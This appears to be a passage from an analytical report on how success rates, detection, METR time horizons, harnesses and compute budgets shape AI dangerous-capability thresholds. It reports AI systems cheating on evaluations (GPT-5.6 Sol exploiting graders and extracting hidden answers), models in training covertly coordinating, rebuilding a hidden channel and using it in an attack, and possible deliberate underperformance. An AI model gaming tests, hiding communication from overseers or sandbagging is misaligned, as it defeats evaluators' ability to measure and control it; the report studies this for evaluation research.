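An attacker can treat detection as one more expense if it doesn't prevent further attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $5 and defenders detect one in 1,000, with each detection costing the attacker $100,000 in lost equipment and access. Detection then adds an average of $100 to the cost of each attempt. At a 1% success rate, this raises the expected cost per success from $500 to $10,500.

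But detection may also put a stop to the whole effort. Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds and d the probability that defenders detect it and end the effort before it succeeds. With the remaining probability, 1 − s − d, the attempt fails unnoticed and the attacker can try again. Call the overall chance of success P. The attacker either succeeds on the first attempt or, after an unnoticed failure, is back at the start with the same chance P as before:

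P = s + (1 − s − d)P

Solving for P gives

P = s / (s + d)

A stealthy system that succeeds on 1% of attempts and has a 0.1% chance of detection on each succeeds before it is detected with probability 0.01/0.011, or about 91%. A conspicuous system that succeeds on 30% of attempts and has a 60% chance of detection on each does so with probability 0.3/0.9, or about 33%. The stealthy system is therefore more dangerous, provided that whoever is using it can keep trying.

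That condition matters a great deal. The stealthy system needs about 91 attempts on average before it either succeeds or gives itself away, while the conspicuous one needs only slightly more than one. If something else limits the number of attempts to n, the chance of success is P multiplied by 1 − (1 − s − d)^n:

| Attempts allowed | Stealthy system (s = 1%, d = 0.1%) | Conspicuous system (s = 30%, d = 60%) |
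|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 33% |
| 100 | 61% | 33% |
| No limit | 91% | 33% |

The stealthy system overtakes the conspicuous one at the 42nd attempt. A test that ignored detection and used pass@10 would score the stealthy system at about 10% and the conspicuous one at 97%. If the test used the 75% mark from Meta's first hacking test, only the conspicuous system would go on to further testing.

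P depends only on the ratio of d to s, so halving the chance of detection, d, helps an attacker with unlimited attempts as much as doubling the success rate, s. This fits the definition in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens something that stands between an actor and a specified harm. The capability becomes "significantly dangerous" when it lets more people cause the harm, or when it substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they can do so. In the formula, reliability raises s and concealment lowers d, so a threshold that mentions only the success rate leaves out concealment.

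The formula simplifies how defenders behave. After a failed attempt, they may become more alert or repair the weakness the attacker was using, which lowers s and raises d for later attempts. They may also notice an attack but fail to stop it. CSIS, citing a timeline of the incident, describes an example from before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered that models in training were using shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat on their tasks. The company fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. So d should count only detections that end the effort. If defenders stop the conspicuous system only one in ten times that they detect it, d falls from 60% to 6% and the system's overall chance of success rises from 33% to 83%.

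How much the attacker loses when detected also matters. If detection closes off only one target, the attacker can move on to the next. With a 33% chance of getting into each of ten separate networks, the conspicuous system has a 98% chance of getting into at least one.

Evaluators rarely measure d. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a test of Anthropic's model by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on a simulated company network. The model completed a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours, in three of ten runs. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI therefore says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

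If s stayed at 30% in a defended network, the chance of eventual success could be anything from 30%, if defenders caught and stopped every failed attempt, to nearly 100%, if they caught almost none. In practice defenders would probably lower s as well. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent attack simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. The attacker achieved 41% to 100% of its objectives in undefended networks and 0% to 55% in defended ones. Most of these researchers work for companies that supply security agents or training networks, so independent replication would help.

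### Repeatable threats and one-chance threats

Searching for software flaws is about as repeatable as a threat can be. An attacker can download a program and work on a private copy, where failures alert nobody, so d is close to zero and the main limit is money. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of less than $20,000. The model found a serious flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but the researchers warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

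They could also check results automatically, because standard tools reliably distinguish real memory errors from a model's false reports. They sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found by an earlier model, and all of them were real. When attempts are cheap and checking is automatic, even a success rate of one in a thousand can be enough.

An attacker may need only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to deal with many. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme to find and fix flaws in important software, the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious ones. By May 2026, the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

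Attempts are harder to repeat once an attacker is inside somebody else's network. Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that an attacker can trade computing power for results when an agent can search for a solution and verify it without human help. Writing an exploit meets both conditions, but moving through a live network or staying hidden in it requires searching partly in the network itself, where one wrong action may end the operation. He suggests watching for companies that successfully sell AI agents to maintain live computer systems, since those agents can also make mistakes they can't undo, such as deleting a customer's main database. If general-purpose models can do that work, they can probably do more of an intruder's work.

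When a physical process uses scarce materials, the attacker has a fixed number of attempts. Suppose a group has enough material for three. At a 1% success rate, it has a 3% chance of succeeding at least once, and at 30% it has a 66% chance. To have an even chance of at least one success, it needs a success rate of about 21% per attempt. With enough material for 100 attempts, it would need less than 1%. Each purchase of more material may also risk detection.

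The relevant success rate is that of the people in the laboratory, which can be far lower than the model's score on written questions. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. But in a trial of laboratory work with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage procedure. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what current models could do.

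A well-equipped laboratory can make use of a much lower success rate. In another study that CSIS describes, researchers had AI models generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. A success rate of a little over 5% was enough because they had the equipment and expertise to test hundreds of designs, which a novice would lack. The physical limits are even stricter in the nuclear case, where perfect answers to design questions cannot replace enriched uranium.

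When there is only one chance, P equals s. An attacker who would gain V from success and lose L from failure comes out ahead on average only if sV is greater than (1 − s)L, that is, if s is greater than L/(V + L). If the loss from failure would be nine times the gain from success, the attacker needs a success rate above 90%. Irregular gives the example of a state-backed group attacking a particular live system, where a failed attempt could have legal or political consequences and permanently close off that route into the system. Expected cost per success is a poor guide to such an operation. It is harder to say whether an AI system that deceives its overseers needs to be equally reliable.

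The threshold for a one-chance threat should be lower than the reliability a cautious attacker would demand. An attacker with little to lose may accept a 10% chance of success, and another may greatly overestimate the chance. There may also be many attackers, in which case society faces repeated attempts even though each attacker gets only one. If 20 groups each make one independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds.

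## How reliability falls as tasks get longer

Many operations covered by safety thresholds would take a skilled person weeks, and AI systems succeed less often on long tasks than on short ones. A success rate therefore means little without a task length, such as the two hours in Meta's checkpoint for loss of control. Most of the evidence on how success varies with length comes from METR, which measures a system's time horizon. This is the length of task that the system completes with a stated probability, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

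### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person a few seconds, converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure.

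METR fits a curve to each system's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of a task in human time and p is the predicted success rate. METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the length at which the same curve crosses 80%, is h divided by 4^(1/β). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and less if β is lower.

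In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The gap does not seem to have narrowed since. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. In a comment on Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Kwa gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what he took to be the same system. That would be a sevenfold gap, though the two figures may come from different versions of METR's task suite.

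These horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long a system works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Since 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has also warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

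The suite has few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated within weeks, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Shorter horizons are also uncertain. On the original suite, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Some of the uncertainty comes from the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

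### A constant chance of failure

One simple explanation for the fall in success is that longer tasks have more steps, and failing any one of them can ruin the whole task. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the time. Doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so a 20-step task succeeds about 12% of the time.

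Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that METR's results roughly follow this pattern. In his model, a system that has got this far in a task has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human work, whether it is near the beginning or the end. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If the hazard is constant, success decays with task length as a radioactive isotope decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. The success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T50), where T50 is the 50% horizon. The horizon at any other success rate p is then

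T(p) = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Under the formula, the 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 1/7, the 99% horizon is 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon is 1/700. A system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's figure of 15.

Requiring a higher success rate can therefore mean that systems cross a threshold years later. METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. Moss estimates that horizons have more recently doubled every 4.3 months, which would shorten the delay to a little over two years. Two developers could both set a threshold at "two-hour tasks" but, by using different success rates,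 require safeguards several generations of systems apart.

This calculation assumes that a failed step ends the task. If a system can recognise a failed step and retry it once, a 90% success rate per step rises to 99%, and the ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 35%. Newer systems seem better at this. Kwa and colleagues found that in 12 of 31 failed runs, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had not worked. The same was true of only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1, a later OpenAI model.

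Ord also noticed that human success fell more slowly than his constant-hazard model predicts. People completed about half of the tasks that took around an hour and a half. Under the model, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. Alternatively, the human results may combine people of very different ability, which would produce a similar curve even if each person had a constant hazard.

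Hamilton (January 2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on. The success rate is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the timescale and k determines whether the hazard falls (k < 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k > 1). Every AI system had a k below 1, with most around 0.6, and the value for humans was about 0.37. Ord accepted this result and withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

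If a system's hazard rate falls as a task goes on, the system succeeds more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, but less often on shorter ones. The table gives the task lengths at which a hypothetical system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach other success rates.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve, β = 1 | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
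| 10% | 33 hours | 90 hours | 74 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 1.1 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 31 seconds |

The horizons from the three curves differ by a factor of about two at 80% reliability and 17 at 99%. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the difference is small enough that Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull, which he finds more plausible on general grounds. In the fits Ord compared, the 99% horizon was one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under METR's curve. He concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

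### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

The falling hazard may also come from averaging over different tasks, as Ord had suggested in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose a system has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is eight hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. On one-hour tasks it succeeds at 92% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, for an average of 58%. On four-hour tasks it succeeds at 71% and 0.4%, for an average of 36%. A single constant hazard that gave 58% at one hour would give only 12% at four hours. The average success rate falls more slowly than that because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones, even though the hazard within each task stays constant.

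GPT-5's reliability varies widely across METR's tasks, even among tasks of similar length. Its 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completes about a third, never completes about a third, and sometimes completes the rest. So "a 50% chance on a two-hour task" mostly describes uncertainty about which task the system will get, rather than how it will do on a second try at the same one. GPT-5 is closer to system B, which always solved the same five tasks out of ten, than to system A, which solved every task half the time.

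Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. They counted how often a system's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, which happened for 83% of system-task pairs. If the success rate depended only on the task's length and the runs were independent, the figure would have been about 60%, since many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given system.

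Runs could also all agree if they influenced one another or shared a fault in the testing software. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared pairs of runs that started around the same time with pairs from different batches, and found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches. This check would usually have missed a modest effect, but differences between tasks are the likelier explanation.

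Because of these differences, requiring several successes in a row shortens a system's horizon less than it otherwise would. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the hazard were constant, the length at which a system had an even chance of succeeding in all four of four runs would be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Merlet Echavarría calculated this stricter horizon, a version of pass^4, from METR's data in a 2026 preprint that Zhao summarises, and found that the ordinary horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long.

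The same differences limit how much an attacker can gain by retrying. If GPT-5's results are typical, an attacker who tried each two-hour task ten times would still fail at about a third of them.

### Whether failure becomes more likely as a task goes on

Zhao proves in a preprint dated November 2026 that a curve of METR's form can't show whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant within a task. If tasks differ enough in difficulty and β is below 1, all three can produce the same curve. Adding more tasks would not help if each system attempted each task only once, because the curve would still be the same in all three cases.

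Repeated runs can distinguish them, at least under some assumptions. In the example with two kinds of task, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 84% of the time for the easy kind and 6% for the hard kind, or 45% on average. A single run of a two-hour task also succeeds 45% of the time. These match because the hazard is constant within each task, so two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run. If the hazard fell during a task, a single run would have to be longer than two hours to carry the same risk as two one-hour runs. It would have to be shorter if the hazard rose.

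On this reasoning, Merlet Echavarría's results suggest a rising hazard, since four successes corresponded to a task only about 2.3 times as long, rather than four times. Zhao analyzed METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any system. In the older data, all five leading systems showed evidence against a constant or falling hazard when Zhao compared runs from different batches. In the newer data, three of five did. But when Zhao used only tasks in the newer data that people had been timed completing, none of the ten leading systems showed a clear effect in either direction.

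The test assumes that runs are independent given the task, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one that carries on. METR's data can't confirm these assumptions. An apparent rise in hazard might mean only that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, though he checked the proofs himself. His result about what the curve can't show follows from established mathematics, and I put much more weight on it than on his tentative evidence of a rising hazard. Ord's revised formula may still describe average success well, but it no longer gives a reason to think that a system which has survived the first hour of an operation is less likely to fail in later hours.

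*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this directly by giving nine older or smaller models the same kind of task at several lengths. In one task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, succeeded every time with chains of two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with 16. A constant hazard would have given about 76% at 16 links, the square of the rate at eight.

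On Mittal's other tasks, accuracy per step in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Both results are consistent with a chance of failure per step that rises during a run. But the tasks were artificial, and some of the paper's projections don't match its own formula. For example, it projects 42% success over eight steps at 61% accuracy per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. The measured rates are more useful than the projections, though those rates may not apply to current systems.

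### How far to trust the 80% and 99% horizons

Variation between tasks matters even more for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon. Moss fitted METR's data with a model from educational testing, in which tasks of the same length vary in difficulty around an average. His "typical" 80% horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, while his "marginal" 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length.

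A system might succeed 80% of the time on one task, 99% on an easier task of the same length, and 17% on a harder one, where the easier and harder tasks differ from the first by the same amount on the model's scale. The typical success rate is 80%, but the average is only about 65%, because a success rate can be at most 20 percentage points above 80% but up to 80 points below it. The tasks would have to be shorter to bring the average up to 80%. When the typical rate is 50%, success rates can rise as far above it as they can fall below it, so the two definitions give the same result.

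In Moss's results, the two 80% horizons differ by about a factor of ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was about 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was less than a minute. METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% figures overstate current ability by roughly a factor of ten, because in practice people want to know how a system will do on a task they haven't picked for its average difficulty.

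Kwa replied that METR's method is already closer to the marginal definition, because it fits one curve to every run at a given length, on both easy and hard tasks. Moss agreed that he had misdescribed METR's method. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, also uses the marginal definition, but his model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspects that Moss overestimated the variation in difficulty by including tasks whose human times are only estimates. Barry recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of METR's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

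So Moss's tenfold gap is a good reason to state which 80% horizon one means, but not to divide METR's figures by ten. The uncertainty is still large. METR gave one system an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while Moss's marginal figure for it was about five minutes and Barry's approach would suggest over an hour. Moss thinks that estimates at this level depend heavily on statisticians' starting assumptions.

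METR also warns that its 80% horizon depends partly on results from very long tasks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and those results affect the slope of the whole curve. If a system improves on tasks that it completes only 20% of the time, the curve can become shallower and the 80% horizon can fall, even if the system does no worse on short tasks. Under a threshold based on the 80% horizon, that improvement could make the system count as less capable.

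Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve than METR's, and it better predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting. In their analysis, tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Switching curves mainly affects the results for older systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and the two curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. But no one knows whether difficulty also levels off or rises sharply at task lengths beyond those METR has tested.

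The time a task takes humans is still a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) inferred the difficulty of METR's original tasks from AI results alone. A straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). But the tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, so tasks that all take two hours could still differ greatly in difficulty.

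METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than it has in its current suite. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of those tasks be faulty. If 2% were impossible because of a broken scorer or a missing file, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to 50% and 80% horizons, but their current length can't be inferred from their growth rate.

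### A threshold stated in hours

Suppose a developer must apply stronger safeguards once a system "can complete software tasks that take a professional two hours". METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours give different verdicts under different definitions:

| What "can complete" means | GPT-5's result | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Average success of at least 50% | 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes | Yes |
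| Average success of at least 80% | 80% horizon probably 23 to 34 minutes | No |
| At least one success on most tasks | About two-thirds of tasks | Yes |
| Success in every run on most tasks | About a third of tasks | No |
| Success in every run on at least one task | About a third of tasks | Yes |

The 80% figure assumes that GPT-5's horizons have the same four-to-sixfold gap that METR found in 2025. Meta's checkpoint of "in most cases" could fit either the first or the fourth definition. Developers could also set the level at the success rate skilled people achieve on the same tasks.

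Anyone who sets a threshold in hours also needs to specify whose working time it refers to. METR's times are meant to reflect how long a task takes someone who is skilled but new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. When METR tested contractors on problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A job that takes a maintainer two hours could therefore take a contractor 10 to 36 hours. The AI systems' results matched what METR would have predicted from the contractors' times.

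The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. AI systems also did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with changing conditions or limited resources. A two-hour horizon on METR's suite is therefore very weak evidence about two-hour laboratory tasks, and may overstate how well the system would do at a two-hour intrusion into a defended network.

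Task length is also a poor measure of threats that an attacker can divide into many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. By the same logic, the roughly one thousand runs in which Claude Mythos Preview searched OpenBSD for flaws count as many separate tasks. A threshold that counted only long tasks could miss a system that does serious damage through many short ones.

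For dangerous work that can't be divided, developers would do better to test tasks of the specified length directly than to estimate a high-reliability horizon from the 50% horizon. They could then report the average success rate, the share of tasks completed in every run, and the share completed at least once. An attacker who can keep trying may need only a 10% success rate. In the earlier table, a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours has a 10% success rate at a task length between 33 and 90 hours, depending on the curve used.

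## What has to be held fixed when a success rate is measured

METR measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes using its own tasks, software and rules about what counts as a solution. With other software or rules, the same model could have a different horizon. A model on its own only generates text. To break into a network, it also needs instructions, a computing budget and a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A success rate describes this whole setup, so a threshold that specifies only the model leaves the evaluator to choose the rest.

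### The harness and its tools

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. These scores measure how efficiently the model plays compared with people, not how often it succeeds, but a harness can raise or lower a success rate in the same way.

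The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and on it Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. Astra scored 96.7% on the other harness with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard one at maximum effort. The 99.9% result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

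OpenAI had run into the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. If a safety threshold had been set at 30%, the model would have crossed it only with the new settings.

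OpenAI looked for those settings because it was puzzled by a low score, but a developer has much less reason to be puzzled by a low score on a test for dangerous abilities.

Scores from different harnesses also get compared by accident. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW had in its own launch coverage, although only the second score came from the standard harness. Astra scores 62.7% on the standard harness, so the improvement is still very large, but more than a third smaller than it appeared.

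Changing the harness doesn't always make a difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's usual harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are sold to programmers. METR randomly resampled its data many times and counted how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code won in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex won in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

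Yet with the same Claude Opus 4.5, *HAL*, a leaderboard for AI agents from the SAgE team at Princeton University, reports that a harness using Claude Code "drastically outperforms" the team's own on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. So with the same model, using Claude Code made no detectable difference on one set of tasks and a large difference on another. Evaluators probably can't tell in advance whether the choice of harness will matter, and have to try more than one.

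Tools raise a similar problem. In a third set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and Astra built navigation and combat solvers for a maze game with guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people it tested had no such help. That justifies leaving the results out of a comparison with people, but not out of a threat assessment, because a criminal would have a code interpreter too.

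A poor harness lowers the score, often with no sign that anything is wrong. Success with one harness shows that the model can do the task, but failure doesn't show that it can't, because another harness might work or the model might have failed on purpose. A developer that wants to rule out an ability should therefore report the best result it can get from several harnesses. Even then, attackers can keep looking for a better one after the model is released.

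### The computing budget

Many measured success rates in cybersecurity depend on how much computing the evaluators allowed. On its narrow hacking tasks, AISI found that success rose steadily with the computing budget for each task, and that models solved about 8% of the tasks only at high budgets. When AISI and Irregular tested older and newer models with larger budgets, both improved, but the newer ones made better use of the extra tokens. Testing with a small budget therefore understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones, which makes progress look slower than it is.

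Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on AISI's simulated company network, with a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI found that results were still improving at that limit and expects them to improve further with a larger budget. The 30% success rate is therefore specific to that budget, and a group that could afford more tokens might do better against the same network.

AISI's limit for its narrow tasks was much lower, at 2.5 million tokens per task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still succeeded on nearly 100% of the longest tasks. Without the limit, success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon reliably, but an attacker could use more tokens.

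A larger computing budget doesn't raise scores on every test. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents…*, every model's score on HealthBench, a medical test, stopped rising within the standard budget. AISI found that a larger budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and hardly helps when feedback is late or missing. For the same reason, repeated attempts are more useful to a hacker than to a novice with ten laboratory protocols. A score on written biology questions therefore probably depends less on the budget than a hacking score does.

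The sensible budget for a test is the one available to the attacker the threshold is about. If a developer is worried about criminals who would spend $10,000 on a target, the success rate at $50 a run is weak evidence of what they could do. Evaluators can also report success rates at several budgets, which shows whether the rate was still rising at the largest budget tested.

### Wording and chance

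Small changes in the wording of instructions can change the result even when the task stays the same. The most systematic evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which reworded each task five ways without changing its meaning. The resulting drop in performance varied greatly between models. In one illustration, an AI travel agent can book a flight "departing Friday morning" but searches for the wrong date when the customer writes "Friday AM".

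Some variation remains even when nobody changes anything. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, to remove deliberate randomness, but results still differed between runs. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they do the arithmetic, and that order can depend on how busy the server is. These differences can change a word early in a long task, which can then change what the agent does in later steps.

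A temperature setting of zero may also misrepresent how people use the model. If the highest success rate requires some randomness, a test at zero measures the system when it is unusually consistent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of zero may overestimate how reliable agents can be when users configure them for the best results.

### What the grader accepts

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a success, which is especially important for some recent models. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source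 code that contained the expected answer.

METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways from the same runs. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical threshold of one 40-hour working week.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Over 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | No |
| METR drops the attempt | about 71 hours | Yes |
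| Counts as success | over 270 hours | Yes |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, and that the last equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours for the first figure and from 13 to 11,400 hours for the second. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement.

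Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The remaining runs are not a random sample either, since they come disproportionately from tasks where the model found no shortcut or didn't look for one. Counting cheating as failure could instead make the 11.3-hour estimate too low, because a model that stole the answer might also have been able to work it out.

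How to count cheating depends on what the threshold is about. For automated AI research, cheating should count as failure, because a model that tricks the grader has produced no research. For cyberattacks, breaking the rules of a test is some evidence of the ability in question, though finding a bug in a test environment may be much easier than breaking into a defended company. If the threshold concerns propensity, the cheating rate is the result to report. METR thinks that rate can depend on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the task, so it should be measured as carefully as any other success rate.

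METR did conclude that the model was not at OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, but it based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR understood that review as a check for confidential information and says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

Graders can also reject good work, so even a perfect agent could look unreliable. In METR's comparison of harnesses, the scoring code failed some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and the researcher had to rescore them by hand. The Princeton team declared CORE-Bench solved only after changing the harness and correcting grading errors. In τ-bench, the customer service test that introduced pass^k, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys or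 ambiguous instructions.

### Consistency is different from robustness

An agent is consistent if it gets the same result under the same conditions, and robust if it gets the same result when conditions change. A single success rate doesn't show how consistent or robust an agent is. Rabanser and colleagues add predictability (how well the agent's confidence matches its performance) and safety (how rarely it breaks rules and how little damage its failures do). They took these four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures.

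| Dimension | What it measures | How to calculate the main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, actions and cost on repeated runs | Variation between runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Performance after changes in wording, data formats or faults | Accuracy under changed conditions, divided by accuracy under normal ones |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches results | Gap between stated confidence and actual success; whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
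| Safety | Rule-breaking and the harm from failures | Frequency of violations; severity of consequences |

Prompt robustness is an agent's success rate with reworded instructions divided by its success rate with the original ones. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks with the original instructions and 45% after rewording has a prompt robustness of 45/60, or 0.75. Because this is a ratio, an agent that succeeds on 2% of tasks with either wording has a perfect score of 1.

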